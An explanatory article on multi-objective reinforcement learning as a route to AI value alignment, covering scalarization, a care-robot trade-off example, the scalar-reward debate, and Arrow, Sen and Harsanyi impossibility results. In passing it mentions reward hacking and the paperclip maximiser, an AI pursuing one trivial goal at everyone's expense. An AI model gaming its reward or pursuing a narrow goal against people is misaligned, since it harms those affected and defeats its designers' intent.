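# Multi-objective reinforcement learning as a solution to value alignment: critiques and limitations

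## What is multi-objective reinforcement learning, and why is it proposed for value alignment?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) trains an artificial agent on several goals at once, with a separate score for each. It is a variant of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Value alignment means making AI systems act in keeping with human values. People hold many values that often conflict, so some researchers have proposed MORL as a better basis for alignment than the usual method, which reduces everything to one number.

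### Rewards, returns and trade-offs

At each step, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Chance normally affects the return, so training aims for the highest expected return. Since expected returns are single numbers, for any two policies, either one is better or they tie.

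MORL replaces the single reward with a reward vector, a list with one number per objective, so each policy also has a list of returns. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Storing more water helps farmers in the dry season but makes a flood more likely. If one policy does better on irrigation and another does better on flooding, their returns alone don't determine which policy is better.

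One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Anyone who wants more of every objective can ignore the dominated policies, but the front may contain many policies, and choosing among them requires further information about which objectives matter more.

Preferences among the objectives are usually expressed as a scalarization, or utility function, which turns the reward vector into a single number. The simplest is the weighted sum, w·r, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. Weighting the rewards at each step gives the same total as weighting the returns at the end, so a weighted sum reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. Other scalarizations don't have this property. For example, suppose a reservoir's safety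 score must be above some level at the end of the season. The score may pass that level in March and fall below it in May, so the rule makes sense only when applied to accumulated totals.

A designer who uses a non-linear function must also choose whether to average returns before or after applying it. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the commuter's employer is relaxed about punctuality, only the average journey matters, and the designer can apply the function to expected returns. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters, so the designer must apply the function to each journey's return and then average the results. The two procedures agree for a weighted sum but can lead to very different policies for any other function.

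If the designer knows the scalarization and it is fixed, a MORL agent can learn the single policy that is best under it. If the scalarization is unknown, likely to change or hard to write down, the agent instead learns a set of policies covering the possible trade-offs, and someone chooses one later. For the reservoir, a local council could make that choice after looking at how each policy would affect farmers and people on the shore.

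### The care robot

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case for applying this to alignment in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They observe that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks others had proposed for constraining AI all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. They argue that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but that the standard approach of maximising the expected value of a single utility doesn't support them well enough. They propose keeping the utilities in a vector and selecting actions by a non-linear rule instead.

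A hypothetical care robot shows what a non-linear rule can add. The robot must weigh a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Suppose it has three options, with illustrative (compliance, autonomy) scores of a1 = (1.0, 0), a2 = (0.5, 1.0) and a3 = (0.7, 0.4). None dominates another. Option a1 secures the treatment by giving the patient no say, a2 leaves the patient free but achieves half the compliance of a1, and a3 is a compromise.

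Let w be the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy. Then a1 scores w, a2 scores 1 − 0.5w and a3 scores 0.4 + 0.3w. Option a3 matches or beats a1 only if w is at most 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and it matches or beats a2 only if w is at least 0.75. No value of w meets both conditions, so a3 never has the highest score.

| Weight on compliance | a1 | a2 | a3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
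| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | a2 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | a1 and a2 tie |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | a1 |

As the weight on compliance rises, the robot switches from a2 directly to a1 and never chooses a3. This is because a3 lies below the straight line joining a1 and a2 on a graph of the two objectives, and a weighted sum can never rank such a point highest.

A thresholded lexicographic ordering can. This rule first secures a set level of the most important objective and only then pursues the next. Put autonomy first, with a threshold of 0.4. Option a1 fails, a2 and a3 pass, and a3 wins because it has the higher compliance of the two. (Somebody still has to choose the 0.4, which is the root of a separate objection.)

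The example works only if the robot may not choose its action at random. If it chose between a1 and a2 by tossing a fair coin, the average result would be (0.75, 0.5), which is better than a3 on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues note that such mixtures can match or beat any single fixed policy, but also that patients would probably object to having their medicines chosen at random. That objection would be reasonable, because a patient who draws a1 gets no autonomy at all, whatever the average. So the argument against weighted sums is sound where randomising is unacceptable, as it often is in medicine, and weaker elsewhere.

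### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, natural and artificial. They imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company. Their reward was a single number, which they thought could also handle several objectives because it can represent a weighted combination of them.

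In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post that summarises a longer reply to *Reward is Enough*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley were alarmed by the pebble collector. It reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a powerful AI that pursues one trivial goal at everyone's expense. They would add rewards for safety, legality and social norms, and keep these separate from the reward for the main goal. *Reward is Enough* had also recommended single-reward methods as more general. The reply argues that vector rewards are more general, because a vector can have any number of entries, and a single reward is just the case with one. According to the post, the disagreement goes back to at least 2015, when Sutton told them after a talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

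*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) helps clarify what the sides disagree about. It proves that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot reproduce strict priority orderings, rules that judge a policy by its worst objective, or threshold rules like the care robot's.

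The proof concerns the whole ranking of policies, from best to worst. A single reward can always make one particular policy rank first, provided that the policy involves no chance and ignores the past. The care robot's designer could write a reward that is highest for a3, but would first have to work out that a3 is the right answer, which MORL's advocates want the agent to do. Skalse and Abate also insist on the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward must put the imperfect ones in the right order too.

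In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the best defence of using a single reward. They identify five axioms that preferences must satisfy for a single reward to capture them. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over from one step to the next. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more than single rewards can, but point out that the additional preferences violate at least one axiom.

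Their discussion of constrained objectives shows how the axiom of independence fails, and the care robot's figures illustrate this. Applied to average results, the threshold rule ranks a3 above a1 because a1 misses the autonomy threshold. Now suppose the robot chooses between two coin-toss gambles. In one it takes a1 on heads and a2 on tails, and in the other it takes a3 on heads and a2 on tails. Both gambles give the same chance of a2, so independence requires the gamble on a3 to rank higher. But the gamble on a1 averages (0.75, 0.5) and the gamble on a3 averages (0.6, 0.7). Both meet the threshold, so the rule ranks them by compliance and puts the gamble on a1 first.

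Advocates can avoid the reversal by scoring each patient's outcome separately and then averaging the scores, like the employer who fines every late arrival. Such preferences satisfy independence, so a single number can express them too, but only if the agent's state includes a running total for each objective. Vamplew and colleagues ask why the agent should not then learn from the separate rewards directly. They add that the combined number would arrive only at the end of a task, which slows learning, but they concede that this does not refute the hypothesis of *Reward is Enough*.

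The advocates of multi-objective reinforcement learning are therefore right about weighted sums, but the defenders of scalar reward have a stronger case than the reply's title suggests about what a single number can express in principle. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which method is more practical. The scalar side has also considered the variety of things people care about. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes a later proposal by Silver and Sutton in which a health assistant combines a user's wish to stay fit with vital signs and other measurements into one reward, and adjusts the mixture as the user responds.

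### What advocates expect to gain

Most lists of the benefits of multi-objective reinforcement learning start with freedom in making trade-offs. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual single-reward workflow, in which engineers guess at some penalties, train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the penalties until the result is acceptable. That result may be far from the best one, and engineers end up making decisions that belong to a government or a patient. Doubling the weight on power output also does not necessarily double the output. Their evidence includes two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study got acceptable results with one reward, and the later one found better policies by trying several utility functions. This is modest support for the multi-objective approach, because an engineer using a single reward could also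 have tried several versions of it.

The second benefit is quick adaptation when preferences change. An agent that has learned a set of policies can switch between them immediately, while a single-reward agent would have to retrain. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), a short overview of the field's uses in alignment, describes an agent that watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of their preferences and picks a policy to match. This benefit is limited to objectives that the designer included. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system with one objective for pollution. When its operators later discover that the air is bad around a school, they must split that objective in two, which changes the learning problem.

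MORL should also make an agent's behavior easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that breaks a vase. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by, say, 3.451, whereas with separate objectives it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. Its owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight, two faults that need different repairs.

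The last claim is that separate rewards are easier to design. In the forum post, Vamplew and colleagues expect people to find a list of rewards and a utility function more intuitive than one complicated formula, and so to make fewer mistakes. They offer this as an opinion, and experiments on reward hacking cast some doubt on it. They also acknowledge that MORL generally needs more computation and that its algorithms are less mature.

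### How strong is the claim?

Advocates differ over how much MORL can do, and some advocates have described it differently at different times. The forum post calls multi-objective approaches "essential to developing human-aligned agents". In the discussion beneath it, one of the authors narrows this to advanced AI built with reinforcement learning, and suggests combining MORL with other methods, for instance by using a set of ethical rules to supply one of the rewards. "Essential" here means necessary but not sufficient. The 2024 overview by Vamplew and colleagues is more cautious, calling MORL a tool and naming the shortage of suitably diverse human feedback as a serious obstacle.

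Language-model training now commonly combines several rewards, for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. One system in the 2024 overview balances 19 objectives. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that the prevailing practice is to combine such rewards into a weighted sum, which is the form of scalarization that fails in the care robot example.

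Bao and colleagues favour vectors of rewards when values conflict, but they treat MORL as only one part of a larger approach that must also represent people who disagree and recognise when the system should ask for more information. They write that MORL "preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy". It can keep a conflict between privacy and usefulness visible, but it doesn't determine whose ranking of the two should prevail.

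## Does it settle how to weigh values, and can it handle many objectives?

Critics of MORL argue that it moves the problem of weighing values without solving it, because an agent with separate rewards still needs a way to decide which matter more. Another concern is that the method becomes unmanageable with more than a handful of objectives.

### The relocation objection

An agent must rank reward vectors to choose between actions, but Pareto dominance leaves the care robot's three options unranked. Any rule that completes the ranking implies a judgment about how much autonomy a gain in compliance is worth. A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between the two. A threshold of 0.4 on autonomy means that no gain in compliance can make up for an autonomy score of 0.39, and that autonomy beyond 0.4 matters only for breaking ties. The reward vectors don't show which judgment is right, so someone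 still has to do the hard part of the problem, which is choosing the weights, the threshold or the order of priority.

A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's forum post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* raised a version of this objection, asking whether an agent that computes a vector of values V and then applies a scalarization function S is just doing "single-objective RL with a more complicated objective", namely S(V). Sutton presumably meant something similar when he told Vamplew and colleagues that no multiobjective problem exists.

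One of the post's authors accepted the description and said the choice of label was semantic, but added that their agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it selects an action. Another author mentioned lexicographic ordering as a truly multi-objective method, since the agent compares vectors of values without combining them. This answers the point about a single number, but the relocation objection still applies because somebody has to decide which objective comes first.

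The commenter's own reasons for liking MORL are a better reply. A person can inspect the vector and can change the scalarization while the agent is running. The commenter compared changing the scalarization to the way hunger and nausea raise or lower the appeal of a plan to eat. Vamplew and colleagues consider this flexibility especially important for alignment because public opinion on climate change, animal rights and public health has shifted quickly.

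Those who give these replies concede that a person weighs the objectives. MORL lets the designer see and revise the weights, which matters a good deal if the first guess is wrong. But this benefit may shrink as the vector grows. The commenter wanted thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary, and nobody could set that many weights by hand. Smith and colleagues warn that the number of ways to combine objectives grows exponentially, so adding objectives may not make an agent easier to predict.

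### What non-linear rules add

How much non-linear rules add depends on whether the designer averages returns before or after applying the utility function, a choice that also arose in the commuter example. Suppose the care robot's utility, u, equals compliance if autonomy is at least 0.4, and zero otherwise. Averaging first gives the scalarized expected return, u(E[R]), and averaging last gives the expected scalarized return, E[u(R)], where R is the list of returns and E is the average over chance.

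| Choice | Average (compliance, autonomy) | Scalarized expected return | Expected scalarized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1.0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a3 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Coin toss between a1 and a2 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The coin toss scores higher than a3 on scalarized expected return, and a biased coin does better still. If the robot picks a1 60% of the time and a2 otherwise, average autonomy is 0.4 and average compliance is 0.8, the most that any mixture of the three can achieve. The best policy under a rule that the designer wrote to protect autonomy therefore gives 60% of patients no say.

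An engineer could have found that mixture without a non-linear rule. At a weight of two-thirds on compliance, a1 and a2 tie for the highest weighted sum, so ordinary training can produce both policies, and the engineer only has to choose the bias of the coin that picks between them. In their survey *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) report that such mixtures can in some cases reproduce the whole Pareto front.

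Under expected scalarized return, the threshold rule does add something, because it selects a3, which no weighted sum would. Choosing at random among the options cannot improve on a3, since an average of several scores cannot exceed the highest of them. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery company with two large clients. If the company sends its truck to one client at random on each run, it treats both fairly on average, but each time one of them gets nothing and may cancel its contract.

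Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent trained on an already combined reward can aim only for expected scalarized return, whereas a MORL agent can aim for either that or scalarized expected return. But expected scalarized return is the criterion that protects individual patients, and a single reward can express it if the agent keeps running totals. MORL's extra option is useful where people care about long-run averages, as with the commuter whose employer is relaxed about punctuality, but it could do harm in medicine. Choosing between the criteria is another value judgement the designer has to make.

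Experiments on small problems give non-linear rules mixed support. Smith and colleagues found that a smooth rule that penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains solved a toy task called BreakableBottles faster than a threshold rule did. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared weighted sums with the Chebyshev function, which scores an option by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal. Weighted sums did worse where the Pareto front curved inward, as it does at a3, but they found more solutions in a second task with three objectives. In that task, the Chebyshev function found slightly more varied solutions but had difficulty finding any that did well on all the objectives.

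### Why the agent must keep count

When the utility function is non-linear and rewards involve chance, the best action may depend on what the agent has already received. Vamplew and Foale (2026) give an example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. An agent's first step earns it (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. It then chooses whether to add 4 to the first objective or the second, and its utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward can always reach (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its current state will choose wrongly half the time, ending with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and a utility of 0, so it averages 2. Researchers therefore give the agent an augmented state, which adds the running totals to its ordinary observations.

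Earlier researchers had missed the consequence in the paper's title, which is that the agent must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because its policy depends on the running totals. An ordinary agent in a stable environment doesn't need these rewards. The requirement causes no trouble in video games or online trading, where the same signals remain available. But robots often train with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or data from inside a simulator, none of which are available in a home. A care robot treating someone over several weeks would probably have to keep measuring that person's autonomy throughout. In some cases the agent doesn't need continued rewards, for instance if the environment involves no chance or if rewards arrive only at the end of a task.

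Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards. In their example, that model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, which is the average of the two possible rewards and never occurs. An agent that had trained on real rewards would then again choose wrongly half the time. They recommend training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if real rewards won't be available later. In an extended version of the example, such an agent takes a safer route that always gives a reward of (3, 3). Its utility of 3 is better than 2 but below the 4 it could reach by observing real rewards.

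### Leaving the choice to a person

Advocates often answer the relocation objection by postponing the choice until someone with the authority to make it can pick from a learned set of policies. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a good example from transplant policy. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and recorded how each affected total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They then discarded the dominated rules. Choosing among the rest still required a value judgement, which they left to policymakers who could see the consequences.

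Choosing a policy from the Pareto front becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, the front can be plotted as a curve, but Deschamps and colleagues note that it is difficult to visualise with more than three. Dominance also eliminates fewer policies. If scores on different objectives were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen policies dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two objectives, but only 1 in 512 with ten. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about 17 objectives for the purchase of a single tank. With 17 objectives, the chance would be 1 in 65,536.

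Software can help infer people's preferences by asking them to compare pairs of policies. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) observe that inferring preferences has received far less attention than the learning algorithms, and that researchers usually assume someone will supply the preferences.

Someone also has to choose the scale for each objective. Smith and colleagues call this calibration and consider it a key unsolved problem, since one objective can dominate the others merely because its numbers are larger. If compliance has a weight of 0.8, the care robot chooses a1. But if autonomy is scored out of 10 instead of out of 1, option a2 becomes (0.5, 10) and beats a1 by 2.4 to 0.8, though nothing has changed for the patient. That mistake is easy to correct once noticed, but dignity and safety are harder to put on a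 common scale because they have no natural units to convert. The loss-averse rule that Smith and colleagues favour also needs a zero point for every objective, to separate losses from gains.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that correct weights always exist. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that some options are "on a par": people can compare them, yet neither is better and they are not equally good. Choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming an architect might be an example. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the matter, and often it doesn't. A scalarization assigns two options either different numbers or the same number, so it must misdescribe any pair that is on a par. Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them, and she holds that parity never justifies settling a choice by tossing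 a coin.

Wang also believes in hard choices but thinks Chang's account engages too little with how particular AI systems work. In Wang's view, a Pareto front doesn't help an agent identify hard choices, because it mixes them with ties and easy choices. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal if cake is one of the objectives, even though choosing between them is easy. An agent that consulted a person whenever neither of two options dominated the other would ask absurd questions, while an agent with a fixed scalarization would never ask. Asking is also sometimes impractical, since a self-driving car selects a new trajectory at every moment.

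Some philosophers hold that hard choices merely reflect ignorance about which option is better, in which case a correct weighting might exist. Wang describes this as a minority view. If Chang is right, the argument supports MORL's practice of keeping the objectives separate but counts against any rule that then combines them automatically when there is time to ask.

### How the cost grows

A designer might try to cover the possible trade-offs by training one policy for each set of weights, in steps of 0.1. This would take as many policies as there are ways to divide ten tenths among the objectives.

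| Objectives | Sets of weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 16 | 3,268,760 |

Researchers sometimes work this way on small problems. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, for example, used 64 sets of weights for its three-objective task. Park and Sung wrote in 2025 that most benchmarks had only two to four objectives, which left open whether the methods would work with more.

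The usual reply is that a single network can replace the 92,378 separate policies by taking the weights as an input and training on randomly chosen ones. Similar weights often call for similar behaviour, so the network can generalise to weights it was not trained on. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork, which takes in the weights and produces the parameters of a whole policy. They found that training on a few sets of weights many times in each round often worked better than training on thousands once each.

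Janwani and colleagues' system learned a range of walking styles for a simulated humanoid robot in about two hours, with six objectives that included smoothness, energy efficiency and arm swing. An earlier system, AMOR, needed five days for seven objectives. Those two runs are not directly comparable, but in benchmark tests they measured speed-ups over AMOR of up to 19 times. This is good evidence that six objectives are now practical, at least in simulation.

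Other recent results are narrower. *One Model for All* (2026) tested a method for steering language models on a separate six-objective task, in which an agent descends a branching tree to collect fruit with different nutrients. The method achieved a higher hypervolume (the volume of outcomes that the learned policies match or exceed) than a baseline trained on weighted sums, but the tree is only six levels deep and has just 64 endpoints.

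*GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports fairly stable performance as the number of objectives quadrupled, given a large enough network and enough training. Each objective was simple and depended on a different product. Because finding the true Pareto front takes a lot of computation, the paper measured the share of available resources the agent used. An agent could use all of them and still ignore the user's weights, so this measure is weak evidence of how well it made trade-offs.

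Park and Sung handled up to sixteen objectives by compressing the reward vector r into a shorter list Ar + b, where A is a table of positive numbers that the system learns during training. Any positive weighting of the short list is also a positive weighting of the original objectives, so a policy that is best for the short list is still Pareto-optimal for the full set. The method outperformed others that compress rewards during training. Compression is possible because real objectives are often correlated, but it bears on the relocation objection. If it merges pain and anxiety in a fixed ratio, the user can no longer trade one against the other, because a learning algorithm has already made that value judgement.

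Reliance on weighted sums is a more general limitation. The hypernetwork in *MO-Playground* learns only policies that are best for some set of weights, and Deschamps and colleagues say the same of most earlier networks of this kind. None of these networks would therefore find a3. Park and Sung explain that covering every weighting is easier than covering every reasonable utility function. So the methods that currently handle many objectives best mostly lack the non-linear rules that made MORL attractive for alignment.

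### Agreement across many objectives and people

A theoretical result gives another reason to keep the list of objectives short. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N agents, some human and some artificial, who exchange messages to reach agreement on M objectives. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of agents.

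Nayebi also proves that a procedure can reach agreement using at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the largest number of possible states in any task. For one broad class of procedures, the minimum number of messages also grows with the number of states, and for agents with limited computing power, the work required can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should look for a small set that people can agree on. But the general minimum amount of communication rises only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so ten objectives would need twice the minimum of five. The number of objectives therefore makes the task intractable only if people have an enormous number of distinct values.

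The bounds also concern communication, not the training of a MORL agent. An agent can learn a Pareto front without people agreeing, and one person can then choose from it even if others object. Giving the others a say requires combining everyone's rankings, and theorems by Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi restrict how this can be done.

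## Do Arrow's theorem and other impossibility results apply?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining several people's rankings into one can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. If the objectives in MORL are like voters and the policies are like candidates, the theorem seems to rule out any satisfactory way of combining objectives.

### Objectives as voters

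The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the conditions formally. In plain words, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no voter's strict preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want.
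- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result ranks any two candidates using only the voters' rankings of those two.

No procedure meets all five when there are at least two voters and at least three candidates. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce an ordering. Suppose three objectives rank policies X, Y and Z as follows:

| Objective | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
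| Safety | X | Y | Z |
| Autonomy | Y | Z | X |
| Cost | Z | X | Y |

Policy X is better than Y on safety and cost, Y is better than Z on safety and autonomy, and Z is better than X on autonomy and cost. Whichever policy the agent picks, another is better on two of the three objectives.

Other procedures violate different conditions. The Borda count awards points for each place in a ranking, so it always produces an ordering, but it violates independence because moving a third candidate up or down can change the points of the other two. A strict priority order, in which autonomy matters only when two policies are equally safe, violates only non-dictatorship. That may be tolerable, since it is less troubling for a safety objective to always prevail than for one person to.

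Objectives may not be enough like voters for the theorem to matter, for two reasons. The first comes from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who argued that a moral value, unlike a person, always ranks given alternatives the same way. A rule for combining values therefore doesn't need to handle every possible set of rankings, so it is unreasonable to require unrestricted domain. This answers the theorem, but if safety, autonomy and cost do rank the policies as above, majority voting still produces a cycle and the designer needs another rule.

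The other reply, from Hayes and colleagues, is that "objectives are not agents." Objectives can differ in importance, and the value of one can depend on how much of another is present. But Hayes and colleagues accept that an altruistic agent may treat other people's utilities as its objectives, in which case the voters are people and the theorem is harder to avoid.

### People as voters

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from raters' choices between its outputs. It treats the raters as voters and the outputs as candidates. Mishra concludes that no voting rule for training a model can respect democratic norms, and that companies whose raters agree could still produce different models by using different rules. Mishra therefore recommends that companies publish their voting rules.

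The choice of voting rule can change the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a 23-voter example in which three well-known methods produce three different winners from the same ballots.

Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that no procedure can always respect unanimous preferences while giving at least two people each the final say on a private matter of their own. Mishra infers that a democratically trained model will always violate some users' private preferences, and that developers should build models for particular groups instead.

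Mishra's illustration of the theorem doesn't work as given. Rater A ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1, so both prefer 3 to 1. Even if B has the final say between 2 and 3, the order 2, 3, 1 respects that shared preference. The conflict would appear if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3 and A had the final say between 1 and 3. B's decision would then put 2 above 3 and A's would put 3 above 1, which places 2 above 1 although both raters prefer 1 to 2.

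Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Arrow's theorem. They write that the usual lesson is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, which allows many voting methods, and that social choice theorists have studied the strengths and weaknesses of each.

One weakness of some voting rules is that they handle near-duplicate options, or clones, badly. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The Borda count, which some standard training methods use implicitly, also handles clones badly, and chatbot answers are often near-duplicates. Identifying this weakness gives useful guidance that a bare statement of impossibility wouldn't.

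Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating ethical principles as voters. Raters would explain their rankings in terms of a fixed list of principles, and the system would learn to score answers on each principle and combine the scores. This approach is close to MORL, and it raises the question of whether scores can do better than rankings.

### What magnitudes add

Arrow let voters submit only rankings because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. Reward vectors also show by how much one policy beats another on each objective. But Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if magnitudes are meaningful for each voter but not comparable between voters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

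Changing the units of a reward can change which option has the higher sum, as it did for the care robot. If X = (3, 1) and Y = (1, 2), X has the higher sum, 4 to 3. If the second reward is measured in units ten times smaller, X = (3, 10) and Y = (1, 20), and Y has the higher sum, 21 to 13. If no choice of units and zero points is the right one, the result shouldn't depend on that choice. Sen's theorem shows that every rule whose results don't depend on it fails at least one of Arrow's conditions.

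Rescaling each reward to a common range doesn't solve the problem. If each objective runs from 0 for the worst available policy to 1 for the best, X and Y tie with a total of 1 each. Adding a policy Z = (1, −8) stretches the second objective's scale, which raises X's total to 1.9 and leaves Y's at 1. Nobody would choose Z, because Y matches it on the first objective and beats it on the second, yet the ranking of X and Y now depends on whether Z is available, which violates independence.

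*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports a similar problem in a system whose voters are ethical theories. The system adjusts each theory's scores by their variance, and a "doomsday" option that every theory rejects can distort the adjustment. Deleting the option doesn't always solve this, because adding a theory that favours doomsday, even one with little credence, would bring the problem back. An alternative, Nash voting, avoids this problem but has trouble with compromises and ignores how much is at stake. The paper suggests that Arrow's theorem may rule out a complete solution.

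Some comparison across objectives is therefore necessary, but it doesn't have to be an exchange rate. The encyclopedia describes three kinds of comparison, any of which makes it possible to satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Each has a counterpart in MORL.

| What the designer can compare | Example from social choice | Counterpart in MORL |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on different objectives | Maximise total welfare | Weighted sum |
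| Levels of different objectives | Maximise the welfare of the worst-off person | Judge a policy by its worst objective |
| Each objective with a fixed line | Minimise the number of people below a poverty line | Thresholded lexicographic ordering |

The fixed threshold helps the care robot's rule rank any set of policies without converting autonomy into compliance. Autonomy isn't a dictator, because compliance decides between policies that both meet the threshold. The rule meets all five conditions as long as the threshold of 0.4 marks a real boundary, such as the minimum say a patient should have in their treatment.

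The grounds that could justify comparing objectives depend on whose values they represent. If the values are all one patient's, that patient can say how much compliance a gain in autonomy is worth. The patient is the right person to ask, although the answer may be rough and, if Chang is right, some choices have no precise answer.

When the objectives are the interests of different people, nobody is in that position. According to the encyclopedia, comparisons are harder to justify if welfare is a private feeling than if it consists of resources or abilities that others can observe. Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 would equate a modest person eating cheap food with someone satisfied only by caviar, which may be unfair to the modest person. An agent that serves many people, each with several values, needs comparisons both across people and across values.

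*Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) trains a set of models and leaves the choice between their actions to users after deployment, so that the system can follow large shifts in preferences. But if users disagree and submit only rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to any procedure that combines the rankings.

### Harsanyi's theorem and non-linear rules

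In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that causes trouble for non-linear rules even when comparisons are possible. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it in a form that suits MORL. Suppose that the preferences for each objective obey expected-utility theory, that the combined preferences do too, and that the combined preferences are indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Then the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant:

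V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The indifference condition means that the combined utility can depend only on the separate utilities. Tossing a coin between two options averages each separate utility, and expected-utility theory requires the toss to average the combined utility too. Only a linear function does this for every coin toss. The result assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it allows negative weights unless the designer also requires the combined preferences to follow unanimous ones.

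Advocates of non-linear rules must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. The care robot's threshold rule violates expected-utility theory when applied to average results, as the reversal between its two gambles showed. The rule satisfies the theory when applied to each patient's outcome, but then it violates the indifference condition. A coin toss between a1 and a2 gives the same average compliance and autonomy as a treatment certain to deliver (0.75, 0.5), so the two options are equally good on each objective. But the rule scores the coin toss at 0.25 and the certain treatment at 0.75.

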